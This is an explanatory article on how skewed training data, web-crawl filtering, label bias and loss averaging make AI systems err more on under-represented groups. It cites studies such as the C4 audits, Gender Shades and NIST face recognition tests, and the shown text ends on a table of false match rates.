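# Unrepresentative training data and how AI systems reproduce and amplify discrimination, hate speech and disinformation

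## Training data, groups and the meaning of representative

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Banks use it to score loan applicants, hospitals to read scans, employers to sort CVs, police forces to match faces, and social media companies to find abusive posts. Chatbots such as ChatGPT also rely on it. The examples, called training data, are mostly records of what people wrote, photographed, labelled and decided. Some groups hardly appear in these records (a group here is any set of people who share a characteristic such as race, gender, religion, disability, language or dialect). Other groups appear often, but in insults and stereotypes, or in the files of institutions that treated them badly. Software that learns from the records can repeat these omissions and prejudices on a very large scale.

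Newspapers, laws and research papers commonly attribute the problem to "biased" or "unrepresentative" data. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses "bias" for systematic errors that favour certain groups or worldviews, and lists poor datasets, faulty design and existing social inequality among its causes. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) argued that "biased data" covers too many different problems to suggest a remedy for any of them. Distinguishing these problems requires some understanding of what a model does with its data.

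### How a model learns

To build a program that tells smiling faces from unsmiling ones, developers gather photographs and label each with the answer they want the program to give, "smiling" or "not smiling". The model they train is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. The weights start out arbitrary, so the first answers are guesses. For each photograph, the training procedure measures how far the model's answer is from the label, then shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the answers are right for most of the training photographs and, if training goes well, for new ones too.

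Training looks for the function f with the smallest average of J(f(x), y) over the training examples, where x is a photograph, y its label and J a penalty for a wrong answer. The average covers only the examples the developers collected. A kind of face that makes up one photograph in a hundred contributes about a hundredth of the average, so getting it right lowers the average very little. The label y may also be wrong, and training fits the model to a wrong label exactly as it would to a correct one.

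A language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, is first trained without human labels, because the text itself contains the answers. The model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a piece of a word), and training raises the probability of the word that actually came next. Suppose that in the training text "the nurse said that" is followed by "she" nine times for every "he". The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual word. If q is the share of "she" in the text and p is the model's probability for it, the average penalty is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p equals q. The model therefore scores best by giving "she" a probability of 90%, whether or not nine in ten nurses are women. Real models sometimes tie a group to an outcome more strongly than the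 data do, which researchers call bias amplification.

Training a model to make such predictions on billions or trillions of examples is called pretraining. Developers then refine the model in post-training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as training it further on chosen examples and rewarding the outputs that human raters prefer. A chatbot's answer therefore depends on at least two bodies of data, and on instructions from the developer and the user.

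### Representative of what?

"Representative" describes a relation between a dataset and something else, not a property of the dataset alone. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, traced the formal method of representative sampling to the 1890s, when the Norwegian statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed replacing full counts with samples that would form an "approximate miniature" of the population. No sample can match the population on every variable, so whoever draws it has to decide which variables matter. Chasalow and Levy found that people use the word to mean typical, proportionate to a population or generally inclusive, and concluded that it "can rarely stand alone". A workable definition is that data are representative when they match a stated target in the respects that matter for the task.

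One possible target for a dataset to represent is the general population, as the census describes it. That suits an opinion poll but not a diagnostic tool for a maternity ward, because about half the records would be men's. For most working systems, a better target is the people the system will be used on, whom Suresh and Guttag call the use population. Data that represent Boston may not represent Indianapolis, and may no longer represent Boston after thirty years. *Predictive Representativity* (2025), a paper on skin cancer detection, adds that even a flawless sample of one population does not guarantee how well a system will perform on another.

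European law tends to judge representativeness against the population a system will be used on. Under a recital of the EU's AI Act, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), data, "including the labels", should be "sufficiently representative" in view of the system's intended purpose. The law does not define "sufficiently", as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out, so until standards do, each provider judges its own data.

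A developer may also aim at a fairer state of affairs than the present one. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, asked each of six current language models thirty times to invent a chief executive in the United States. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of actual US chief executives and 49.8% of residents, and an equal split would be 50%. The models overshoot all three figures, but by anything from 27 points to 67. (Web text is unlikely to contain such a majority of female executives, so post-training is the likelier cause.)

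Zheng and colleagues argue that the present workforce is partly a product of barriers and discrimination, so anyone who uses it as the standard needs a reason, such as wanting to simulate the workforce. For invented characters, they defend using the resident population as the target, but allow that someone may propose a better-argued one. When they replaced resident-population targets with equal shares in a wider test on race, religion and sexual orientation, leaving the models' outputs unchanged, the verdict changed in 12.8% to 40.0% of the comparisons, depending partly on how big a gap the evaluator tolerated.

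Even when the target population is named, researchers differ on how a dataset should match it. If a group makes up 5% of the population, it also makes up 5% of a proportionate sample, and Suresh and Guttag note that this may be too few for a reliable model. Other researchers therefore call a dataset representative when every subgroup has an equal share, although it would be skewed by polling standards. Engineers of safety-critical systems interviewed for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) moved further from proportional sampling. They wanted data covering the situations in which a system must behave safely, however rare. One of them, who works with data from vehicle fleets, said that the worst crashes destroy the equipment that would have recorded them, a gap that no sampling plan could close.

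### Three faults that look alike

Suresh and Guttag tell a story about two colleagues. One builds a smile detector and notices that it misses more smiles on women's faces. She collects more pictures of women and the detector improves. The other builds a model that uses human ratings of past candidates to predict who is suitable for a job, and it rates women lower. He too collects more data on women, but the model's results don't change.

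The smile detector had the simplest fault, which is that a group was missing or rare in its training data. The right remedy for this fault is better sampling. ImageNet, a very widely used image collection, has the same fault. About 45% of its pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a model trained on it was worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India than in those from North America and Western Europe.

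A more representative sample does not help when the data accurately describe an unjust world. Researchers now call this problem historical bias. Chasalow and Levy retell a case from the 1880s, when American life insurers charged Black customers the same premiums as white ones for two-thirds of the benefit. The insurers pointed to the 1870 census and other figures, which showed higher death rates among Black Americans. This was unsurprising so soon after slavery, and a bigger or better sample would only have confirmed it. Campaigners who won laws against the practice in several northern states argued that death rates could change, so figures from the slave era were a poor guide to how long free people would live. They also argued that equal treatment was a matter of right, whatever the figures showed.

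The hiring model's labels were wrong for women because the raters had marked them down. The ratings were a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. Medical diagnoses are also a proxy. Doctors more often miss conditions in women when the main symptom is pain that the patient reports, so being diagnosed with a condition is a less accurate proxy for having it among women than among men. If such errors were random, enough data would average them out, but errors biased against one group remain however much data is collected. Suresh and Guttag formalize this by separating the function that selects people for the dataset from the function that turns the truth about each person into a recorded label. Collecting data on more people changes only the first function. A perfectly representative sample therefore fixes the problem of a missing group but does not correct biased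 labels or injustice in the world.

To compare the effects of missing groups and wrong labels, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, deliberately damaged the training portions of seven datasets and tested the resulting models on undamaged records. In one dataset, from the 1994 US census, the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. With the training data intact, the share of high earners the model recognised was 8 percentage points higher among men than among women. Deleting every woman from the training data raised the gap to 21 points. Keeping all the women but relabelling one in five high-earning women as low earners also raised it to 21, and relabelling all of the high-earning women raised it to 55. On chest X-rays, deleting the women widened the gap from 1 point to 6, while marking every sick woman as healthy widened it to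 48. In most of the other comparisons, deletion made no measurable difference.

Ceccon and colleagues add that once a fifth of a group's favourable labels are wrong, leaving the group out can serve it better than including it. The evidence for this is weaker, because in five of the six cases that support it, the advantage is smaller than the variation between runs. Most of the models were also simple ones that used tables of census, court or credit records, where much the same features presumably predict the outcome for everybody. A face or dialect that never occurs in training is harder for a model to handle, and Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their result to justify neglecting inclusion. They also concede that a dataset's numbers may not show whether it misrecords a group or correctly records a real difference. Telling the two apart requires knowing how the records were made.

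### Errors, harms and discrimination

When a system looks for something harmful, a false positive is a harmless case that it flags and a false negative is a harmful case that it misses. When it looks for something desirable, such as good job applicants, a false negative is a good applicant it passes over. Overall accuracy can hide large differences between groups, so evaluators compute each error rate separately for each group. The false positive rate, for example, is the share of a group's harmless cases that the system flags.

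British police search a database of more than 19 million custody photographs for faces that resemble a suspect's. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software and found false positive rates of 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, Quinn reports in *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*. At those rates, 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database would produce 4 wrong matches if the subjects were white and 550 if they were Black. These rates apply at a low setting of the match threshold, the score above which the software reports a resemblance. Police chiefs raised the threshold in 2024, which greatly reduced the disparity. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the share of searches producing a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained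 of lost leads, and the chiefs reversed the change a month later. Some of the lost leads were surely wrong matches, but a higher threshold also misses more real ones. The Home Office has since bought a replacement that it describes as free of statistically significant bias. The error rates don't show whether training data caused the disparity, but the choice of threshold affected its size.

The two broad kinds of harm are allocative and representational. An allocative harm denies a group a job, a loan, medical care or some other good. A representational harm demeans, stereotypes or erases a group, even if no one loses anything else. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a search engine that shows advertisements about criminal records more often beside African American names. This is a representational harm, and it also leads to an allocative harm if a lender turns down an applicant as a result.

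The law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification, such as a minimum height for a job that does not need it. American lawyers speak of disparate treatment and disparate impact. Deleting the gender column from a dataset does not rule out either kind, because other columns can act as proxies for gender. Given a man and a woman from the census data without that column, Ceccon and colleagues' classifier correctly identified which was which about 93% of the time. Lawyers disagree about whether a decision based on such a close proxy is direct or indirect discrimination. Laws also differ in which characteristics they protect. *Bias in algorithms* (2022),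 from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), calls for protection on at least the grounds of sex, ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation, gender identity and gender expression.

### Hate speech and falsehood

Hate speech is an attack on people because of a group characteristic, but definitions differ beyond that. A 2008 EU law required member states to punish public incitement to hatred on grounds such as race, religion and national origin, but left out sex and sexual orientation. The United States constitution protects much speech that European countries punish, and platforms write and revise their own rules. These differences affect the training data, because a post that one company's annotators mark as hateful may count as merely rude under another's rules. A detector trained on either company's labels will apply that company's definition.

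Disinformation is false information that someone spreads to deceive. Misinformation is false information that people spread whatever their intent, so it includes disinformation, although some writers use the word only for honest mistakes. The same false story can be disinformation when a propaganda office publishes it and an honest mistake when a reader forwards it. Intent is hard to prove from the text alone, and even harder to attribute to a chatbot that repeats the story.

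### From collection to reuse

Data pass through roughly six stages, and a skew can enter at any of them.

1. Collection. Developers gather text, images or records. For language models much of the text comes from the web, and the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 describes training sets as overwhelmingly English and Western.
2. Filtering. They remove duplicates, junk and material they judge harmful, and may throw out harmless writing along with it.
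3. Labelling. Annotators, or old decisions such as hirings and arrests, supply the answers. A language model meets most of its human judgements after pretraining, so here the order is looser than the list suggests.
4. Training. The procedure fits the weights to the examples, and the choice of objective decides which errors cost most.
5. Use. Somebody sets a threshold, writes instructions or connects the model to a search engine. With search comes retrieval, which means looking up documents at the moment of answering. If a chatbot repeats a lie from a page it retrieved a minute ago, cleaner training data may not help.
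6. Reuse. Outputs, and decisions that people base on them, become new data. Suresh and Guttag describe a factory that watches one group of workers more closely than the rest. It records more of that group's mistakes, and the record then seems to justify watching them more closely still.

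## How web data are collected and filtered, and whose writing is lost

Most open training sets for language models start from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has regularly copied part of the public web since 2008 and shares the copies for free. The archive for February 2026 holds 2.1 billion pages from 37.1 million registered domains, according to Common Crawl (2026). In *Q2 2026 Update*, a message to the archive's users, Skrenta (2026) wrote that the archive should be "representative of the open web". But the open web does not represent the people who use chatbots, and most pages are removed before training.

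### Who is online and what the crawler reaches

People without internet access don't write web pages. *RESULTS* (2022), from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimated that 93% of Japanese speakers, 65% of English speakers and 41% of Hindi speakers were online. These shares have presumably risen since, but training sets also contain writing from earlier years.

*The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that English was the main language of 40.6% of pages in the July 2026 crawl, compared with 1.35% for Turkish, 0.70% for Persian and 0.65% for Arabic. By OBDILCI's count, English has 13.0% of the world's speakers and Arabic 3.5%. That count includes second-language speakers and seems to count multilingual people once for each language they speak. English's share of pages is therefore about three times its share of speakers, while Arabic's is less than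 a fifth of its share.

It is unclear how much of this gap comes from the web and how much from the crawler. The survey company W3Techs finds English on 49.6% of websites and Arabic on 0.6%, similar to their shares in Common Crawl. OBDILCI estimated in 2022 that English made up 19.6% of web content and Arabic 3.1%. If OBDILCI is right, the crawler misses most Arabic pages, whereas W3Techs' figures suggest that few exist. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, warns that Common Crawl probably understates how much text exists online in some smaller languages, including Khmer, Tigrinya, Assamese and Dzongkha, none of which uses the Latin alphabet.

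A crawler starts from a list of addresses and follows the links it finds. Common Crawl said that one earlier crawl started from the homepages of the top 60 million sites and went at most six links deep, with extra samples of pages in 130 less-represented languages. Sites that few others link to presumably rank low, so a crawler can easily miss a small community's pages. Volunteers have suggested better starting points since October 2024, and Common Crawl has added more than 4,700 of their non-English addresses.

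The crawler does not select sites for the quality of their text either. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) compared Common Crawl's coverage of 5.7 million sites with the share of good text on each, and found a correlation of −0.08, close to zero. It estimates that Common Crawl missed about 58 million good pages. Text counted as good if an automatic scorer rated it highly, and such scorers have biases of their own.

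### Publishers that block crawlers

A website can post a file called robots.txt that lists pages crawlers should not visit. Compliance is voluntary, but Common Crawl complies and limits its requests to avoid overloading servers. It warns that highly ranked sites tend to be underrepresented in its data. A block prevents future copying but does not remove pages already archived. Since developers often pool many years of crawls, the missing writing is mostly recent.

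If large news publishers block the crawler while spam sites, shops and propaganda outlets do not, edited reporting becomes a smaller part of the crawl. C4, a training set that Google researchers filtered from the April 2019 crawl, gives a hint of the consequences. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mention "Jewish" or "Arab". The positive share was 73.2% for "Jewish" and 65.7% for "Arab", a gap of 7.5 points. The gap was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles, and there was none in Al Jazeera's. Without those two outlets, the gap in C4 would probably be slightly wider.

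Small languages are more exposed to publisher opt-outs. *Infini-News* (2026) plotted article counts for some low-resource languages (those with little digital text) in Common Crawl's separate news archive. These languages have between ten thousand and a million times fewer articles than the largest languages. In some months the crawler finds no eligible publisher in such a language, and in others it finds only one, so a single opt-out could remove all of that language's news coverage.

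### Language labels, clean-up rules and duplicates

Much of what web crawlers collect is menus, error messages and legal boilerplate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) examined 194.9 billion page captures from 2019 to August 2026 and found that 58% loaded properly and yielded at least 500 characters of clean text.

Software then guesses each page's language. The program that Common Crawl uses recognises 160 languages, so it mislabels pages in any other language or leaves them unlabelled. C4 includes only pages that a similar program judged to be English with a probability of at least 99%. That threshold tends to exclude pages that mix languages, and probably pages in dialect too. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automatic filters on African American Language, the rule-governed variety of English that many but not all Black Americans speak.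 Language identifiers were among the filters that gave it lower scores than they gave the English associated with white Americans.

Simple rules then filter the text by length and punctuation. C4's builders dropped lines with fewer than three words or no closing punctuation, and pages with fewer than five sentences. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026, *TildeOpen LLM*) discarded documents of under 50 words when building TildeOpen, a model for 34 European languages. Such rules remove menus and advertisements, but also poems, lyrics and chat. The African American tweets in Deas and colleagues' tests averaged about 20 words, so most would fail a 50-word minimum whatever they contained.

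Removing duplicates prevents a news story reprinted on a hundred sites from counting a hundred times. Bergmanis and colleagues first deleted repeated lines. They then marked a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences had already occurred, and a document if more than half of its paragraphs were duplicates. They ran this second check across the whole collection for most languages, but only within each source for French and German. They skipped it for English, which was too large, and relied on whatever duplicates the original compilers had removed. The smaller languages therefore went through the more thorough check, but the study did not measure whether their speakers lost useful text as a result.

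### Word blocklists

Developers have good reason to filter further, since raw crawls contain pornography and hate speech. C4's builders used a public list of obscene words, originally compiled to keep a search engine's suggestions clean, and deleted every page that contained any word on it. This method ignores context, so it deletes a clinic's leaflet that uses the word "sex" along with pornographic pages, and friendly talk among people who use a slur for their own group along with attacks on them.

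Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version that skipped this step. The blocklist had removed 30 million of 395 million pages (under 8%) but 21% of the text, so the deleted pages were on average about three times as long as the rest. Longer pages are more likely to be deleted when a single word is enough. The researchers sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law and politics.

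They also examined whose English the blocklist removed. They could not identify the writers, so they used a statistical model, trained on 60 million tweets and census data, that links words to the racial and ethnic make-up of the areas where they are common. They gave each page the most probable of four labels. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned, against 6.2% of white-aligned pages and 7.2% of the remaining category. In the finished C4, 97.8% of pages were white-aligned, 0.09% Hispanic-aligned and 0.07% African American English.

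To examine the effect on text about minorities, Dodge and colleagues calculated how strongly 22 kinds of identity term were associated with deletion. They used pointwise mutual information, which is positive when a term and deletion coincide more often than they would by chance. Words for sexual orientation, including "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", scored higher than words for race or ethnicity, though the scores don't show what share of pages was deleted. The researchers also read a sample of 50 deleted pages. Most were the kind of material the list was meant to remove, but they judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual, including several about same-sex marriage or dating.

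The dialect figures need more caution than they usually get. Deas and colleagues asked three speakers of African American Language to read C4 pages that the same statistical model had assigned to their dialect. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages to which the model gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those to which it gave over 90%. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The 42% removal rate therefore applies to pages with certain vocabulary, and perhaps fewer than half of those contain the dialect. The direction of the finding still seems right. In Deas and colleagues' own counts, the blocklist removed 37% of such pages and reduced the frequency of every grammatical feature of the dialect that they tracked, such as "he running" for "he is running".

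Newer filters often replace the word list with a toxicity classifier, a model trained on labelled comments to recognise abuse. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied both kinds of filter to samples from the August 2024 crawl and counted how many mentions of real people each removed, grouping the people by gender and origin. The "post-colonial" group covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table also includes two quality classifiers, which score a page by its resemblance to Wikipedia or to OpenWebText, a collection of pages popular on Reddit.

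| Share of mentions removed | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier from the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The toxicity classifier removes far less text than the blocklist but, like the blocklist, disproportionately removes text about women. This is partly intended, as the Western women who lost the most mentions were pornographic actors. The quality classifiers remove much more text, and more of it is about men. They are also poor at removing abuse. The OpenWebText classifier kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful.

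The follow-up study *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) found that, among sentences flagged by at least one of four filters, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people (people who are not transgender). These rates greatly overstate how much ordinary text a developer would lose, but they suggest that the list disproportionately flags mentions of transgender people compared with the other filters. Two linguistics students would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged sentences they read, although the sample deliberately included many on which the automatic systems disagreed.

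### Quality classifiers

The quality classifiers in the table follow the recipe for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt OpenAI's filter from its published description. They trained a classifier to distinguish reference texts, taken from Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText as examples of good writing, from random Common Crawl pages, used as examples of bad writing. The classifier's score is P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)), where x records the words and short phrases on the page, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A page scores well if its wording resembles that of the reference texts. The people who write and select those texts are an unusual group. OpenWebText collects pages linked from Reddit, where men made up 71% of users in 2016, and 1% of its sites supply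 75% of its documents, with British and American news outlets supplying the most.

Gururangan and colleagues used 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, which gave them writing of one kind from many places. They compared each newspaper's average score with census and school data. Other things being equal, scores rose by one percentage point for every 14-point increase in the urban share of the county's population, so a newspaper in a wholly urban county would score about seven points above one in a wholly rural county. Scores also rose by one point for every 17-point increase in the share of local adults with degrees, or every doubling of house prices, and larger schools scored higher. These effects are modest, and all the factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools.

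Subject and style mattered more. Among opinion pieces, one entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points above one about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five points. Pulitzer Prize-winning poems and plays scored below fan fiction. The filter also failed to separate truth from falsehood, giving articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets much the same scores.

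Current classifiers are trained on another model's ratings. To build FineWeb-Edu, a widely used subset of the open FineWeb corpus, developers had a large language model rate pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a small model to imitate the ratings, and kept pages that scored at least 3. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether writing style affects such scores. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia and told it to keep the information unchanged. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two similar classifiers rose more. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the pages were rejected before the rewrite and accepted after it. The rewriting model's mistakes may explain some of the increase, but scores rose in all 26 subject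 areas examined. This kind of filtering therefore still puts people who explain things informally at a disadvantage.

The dialect counts point the same way. Deas and colleagues examined 12 open corpora with the tweet-based model, and found African American Language in 0.18% of the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2, 0.07% of C4, 0.03% of FineWeb and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu. The model's errors affect all four figures, and a collection of textbook-like prose will naturally contain little dialect. But 13 of the 16 filters in their direct test were also more likely to remove the dialect than white-associated English. (Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good writing, so the older recipe is not always the harsher one.)

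Better filters would restore only part of what is missing. Most of the filters scored transcripts of natural African American conversation above tweets and lyrics, but few such transcripts are online. The text in C4 is often a poor substitute. About 12% of the pages labelled as African American English overlap with hip-hop lyrics. Readers thought 51% of the pages in which they found features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some of these pages came from companies imitating the dialect to sell things.

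Strict filters also do more harm to languages with less text online. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, a 2026 study of such filters, kept the best-scoring 10% of the Arabic text in FineWeb2, FineWeb's multilingual counterpart. So little was left that the study had to repeat it ten times to fill its training run, whereas in other languages the model saw each passage at most twice.

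### The final mixture

Finally, developers decide how often to use each source in training. GPT-3's mixture was about 60% filtered Common Crawl, 22% pages popular on Reddit, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia, so a page from a favoured source could be used many times more often than an ordinary one.

Changing the mix of training text can also help small languages. EuroLLM, a model meant for Europe, drew half its training text from English and only 9% from all the continent's smaller languages together, according to Bergmanis and colleagues. For TildeOpen, they repeated text in the smaller languages up to about 2.4 times and cut English to a fifth of the total. Latvian rose from 9.8 billion tokens to 22.9 billion. Latgalian, a regional language of Latvia, rose only from 0.01 billion to 0.03 billion, because repetition cannot supply text that nobody wrote or collected. They also used roughly equal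 amounts of each language at the beginning and end of training.

The same team's effort to remove Russian propaganda shows how a justified filter can also remove other writing. After blocking known propaganda outlets, the team sorted the remaining Russian text into 200 topics and deleted those with keywords on geopolitics, history, war or LGBT matters, about 5% of the documents. This method cannot distinguish propaganda from writing by Russians who oppose the war, or attacks on gay people from gay people's accounts of their own lives.

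Separately built corpora look alike in their political balance. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify samples from four open pretraining sets. About one document in twenty had a clear political leaning, and among these, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. For the open model OLMo 3, the ratio was 1.77 in the broad first-stage data and 1.66 in the more strictly filtered second-stage data. Stricter filtering did not increase the imbalance in OLMo 3's data, and the imbalance may already have been present in the web text.

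### Closed corpora

All these audits depend on developers publishing their data, which the leading companies do not do. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls the origins of pretraining data "complex, layered, and opaque". Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports, the latest from 2024, and found that several, including those for GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3, did not describe any filters for harmful content. Google's report on Gemini mentioned safety filtering under the company's own policies but gave no detail.

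Researchers therefore study open corpora in place of closed ones. Open corpora provide reasonable evidence of how a given type of filter behaves, because anyone can run the filter on known text. But they are weak evidence of how much African American or Arabic writing a particular chatbot learned from, since its developer may have licensed books, collected other pages or weighted the sources differently. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz list Meta's Llama 3 among the models whose developers used quality classifiers, but outsiders cannot measure whose pages those classifiers removed without the training data.

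## Why error rates rise for groups with few examples

A group's writing or photographs may make up only a small share of the training data, even if they remain after collection and filtering. Models tend to make more mistakes on such groups because their examples count for little in the average error that training minimises, and because a few examples are a poor guide to the rest of the group.

### How an average neglects a small group

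The average loss over all examples is also a weighted sum of the average losses for each group. With two groups,

L(f) = p_A L_A(f) + p_B L_B(f),

where p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of the training examples, and L_A(f) and L_B(f) are the model's average losses on them. If group B supplies 5% of the examples, training will accept a change that lowers B's loss by 19 points only if it raises A's by less than one.

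A word might appear in 950 posts by group A, 90% of them abusive, and in 50 posts by group B, 10% of them abusive. Real hate-speech detectors run into this problem with some dialects. A detector whose only input is the word must treat all 1,000 posts alike. If it flags everything, it wrongly flags 95 harmless posts by group A and 45 by group B. Its error rate is 14% overall, but 10% for A and 90% for B. Flagging nothing would be wrong 86% of the time, so training produces a detector that flags everything.

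If the data is balanced, with 500 posts from each group, flagging every post misclassifies about 50 of A's posts and 450 of B's. Flagging none misclassifies about 450 of A's and 50 of B's. Half the answers are wrong either way, because no single rule for the word suits both groups. Balancing helps only if the model also receives context that separates the two uses. With perfect context, it could flag A's posts and clear B's, and the error rate would be 10% for both groups.

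Using the context would prevent 40 of the 140 mistakes in the original data and 400 of the 500 in the balanced data. This difference matters because training often penalises complicated models. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified neural network trained to minimise the loss summed over groups plus a term λ‖w‖², which grows with the size of the model's weights w. If the weights needed to handle the context increase this penalty more than they reduce the average loss, training leaves them close to zero. A rare group's context reduces the average loss only slightly, so the model stops using it first.

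Group B's small sample also makes its rate of abusive posts hard to estimate. Five of its 50 posts are abusive, which is 10%, but the true rate among all of group B's uses of the word could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. For group A, which has 950 posts, the range is between 88% and 92%. A developer can count each of group B's posts 19 times to give the groups equal weight, but this adds no information about group B, and any mislabelled post is also counted 19 times.

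A shortage of examples does less harm when the groups have more in common. In the chest X-ray experiment by Ceccon and colleagues, training without women widened the gap between the sexes only modestly. Most of what a model learns about diseased lungs from men's X-rays presumably applies to women's. By contrast, what a detector learns from the 950 posts by group A is wrong for group B.

### Gender Shades

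Averages also hide errors on small groups when developers test a finished system. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined IJB-A, a set of face photographs that the US government released as a geographically diverse benchmark. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people in it and lighter-skinned men 59.4%. A product that failed on a third of the darker-skinned women would lose only about 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy.

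They therefore built their own benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers combined the three lighter types into one group and the three darker types into another. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies a face as male or female. The table shows the share of each group that the software misclassified.

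| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker women were 21% of the benchmark but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the mistakes, depending on the product.

The obvious explanation is that the companies trained on few darker women, but none disclosed its training data. Buolamwini and Gebru tested another explanation, that the African portraits were worse photographs. The South African portraits were sharp and consistently lit, and they showed both lighter and darker people. In these portraits, Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the darker women and nobody else. The comparison groups were small (about 27 lighter women), but poor photography does not explain the whole gap.

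Skin colour alone does not explain the errors either, because Face++ did slightly better on darker men than on lighter men. A tendency to classify darker faces as male would produce both its very low error rate for darker men and its very high error rate for darker women. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a woman, that were less common in the training data. Their study provides strong evidence that the errors were unequal, but much weaker evidence about what caused the differences.

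### Tests of face recognition

Unlike software that guesses someone's gender, face recognition software scores how similar two photographs are and declares a match if the score passes a threshold. A false match occurs when the software matches photographs of two different people, and a false non-match occurs when it fails to match two photographs of the same person.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, published a large study of facial recognition software in December 2019 and found differences between demographic groups in most of the algorithms. Its main finding was that the gaps were much larger for false positives than for false negatives. False positive rates were higher for women, for East Asian and African people, and for the old and the very young. But the gaps varied a great deal between algorithms. The Security Industry Association's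 *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* stresses that six suppliers had search algorithms with undetectable differences in false positives. The association represents companies that sell the technology, but its point that large gaps are not inevitable is fair.

They have not gone away, though. *Face Recognition*, a June presentation by a NIST scientist (Grother, 2026), gave results for an algorithm that the company Innovatrics submitted in 2023. The threshold was set so that about 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people would produce a false match. When both people were from the same country and of the same sex and age group, the actual rates were as follows.

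| Group | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | about 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | about 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | about 1 in 72 |

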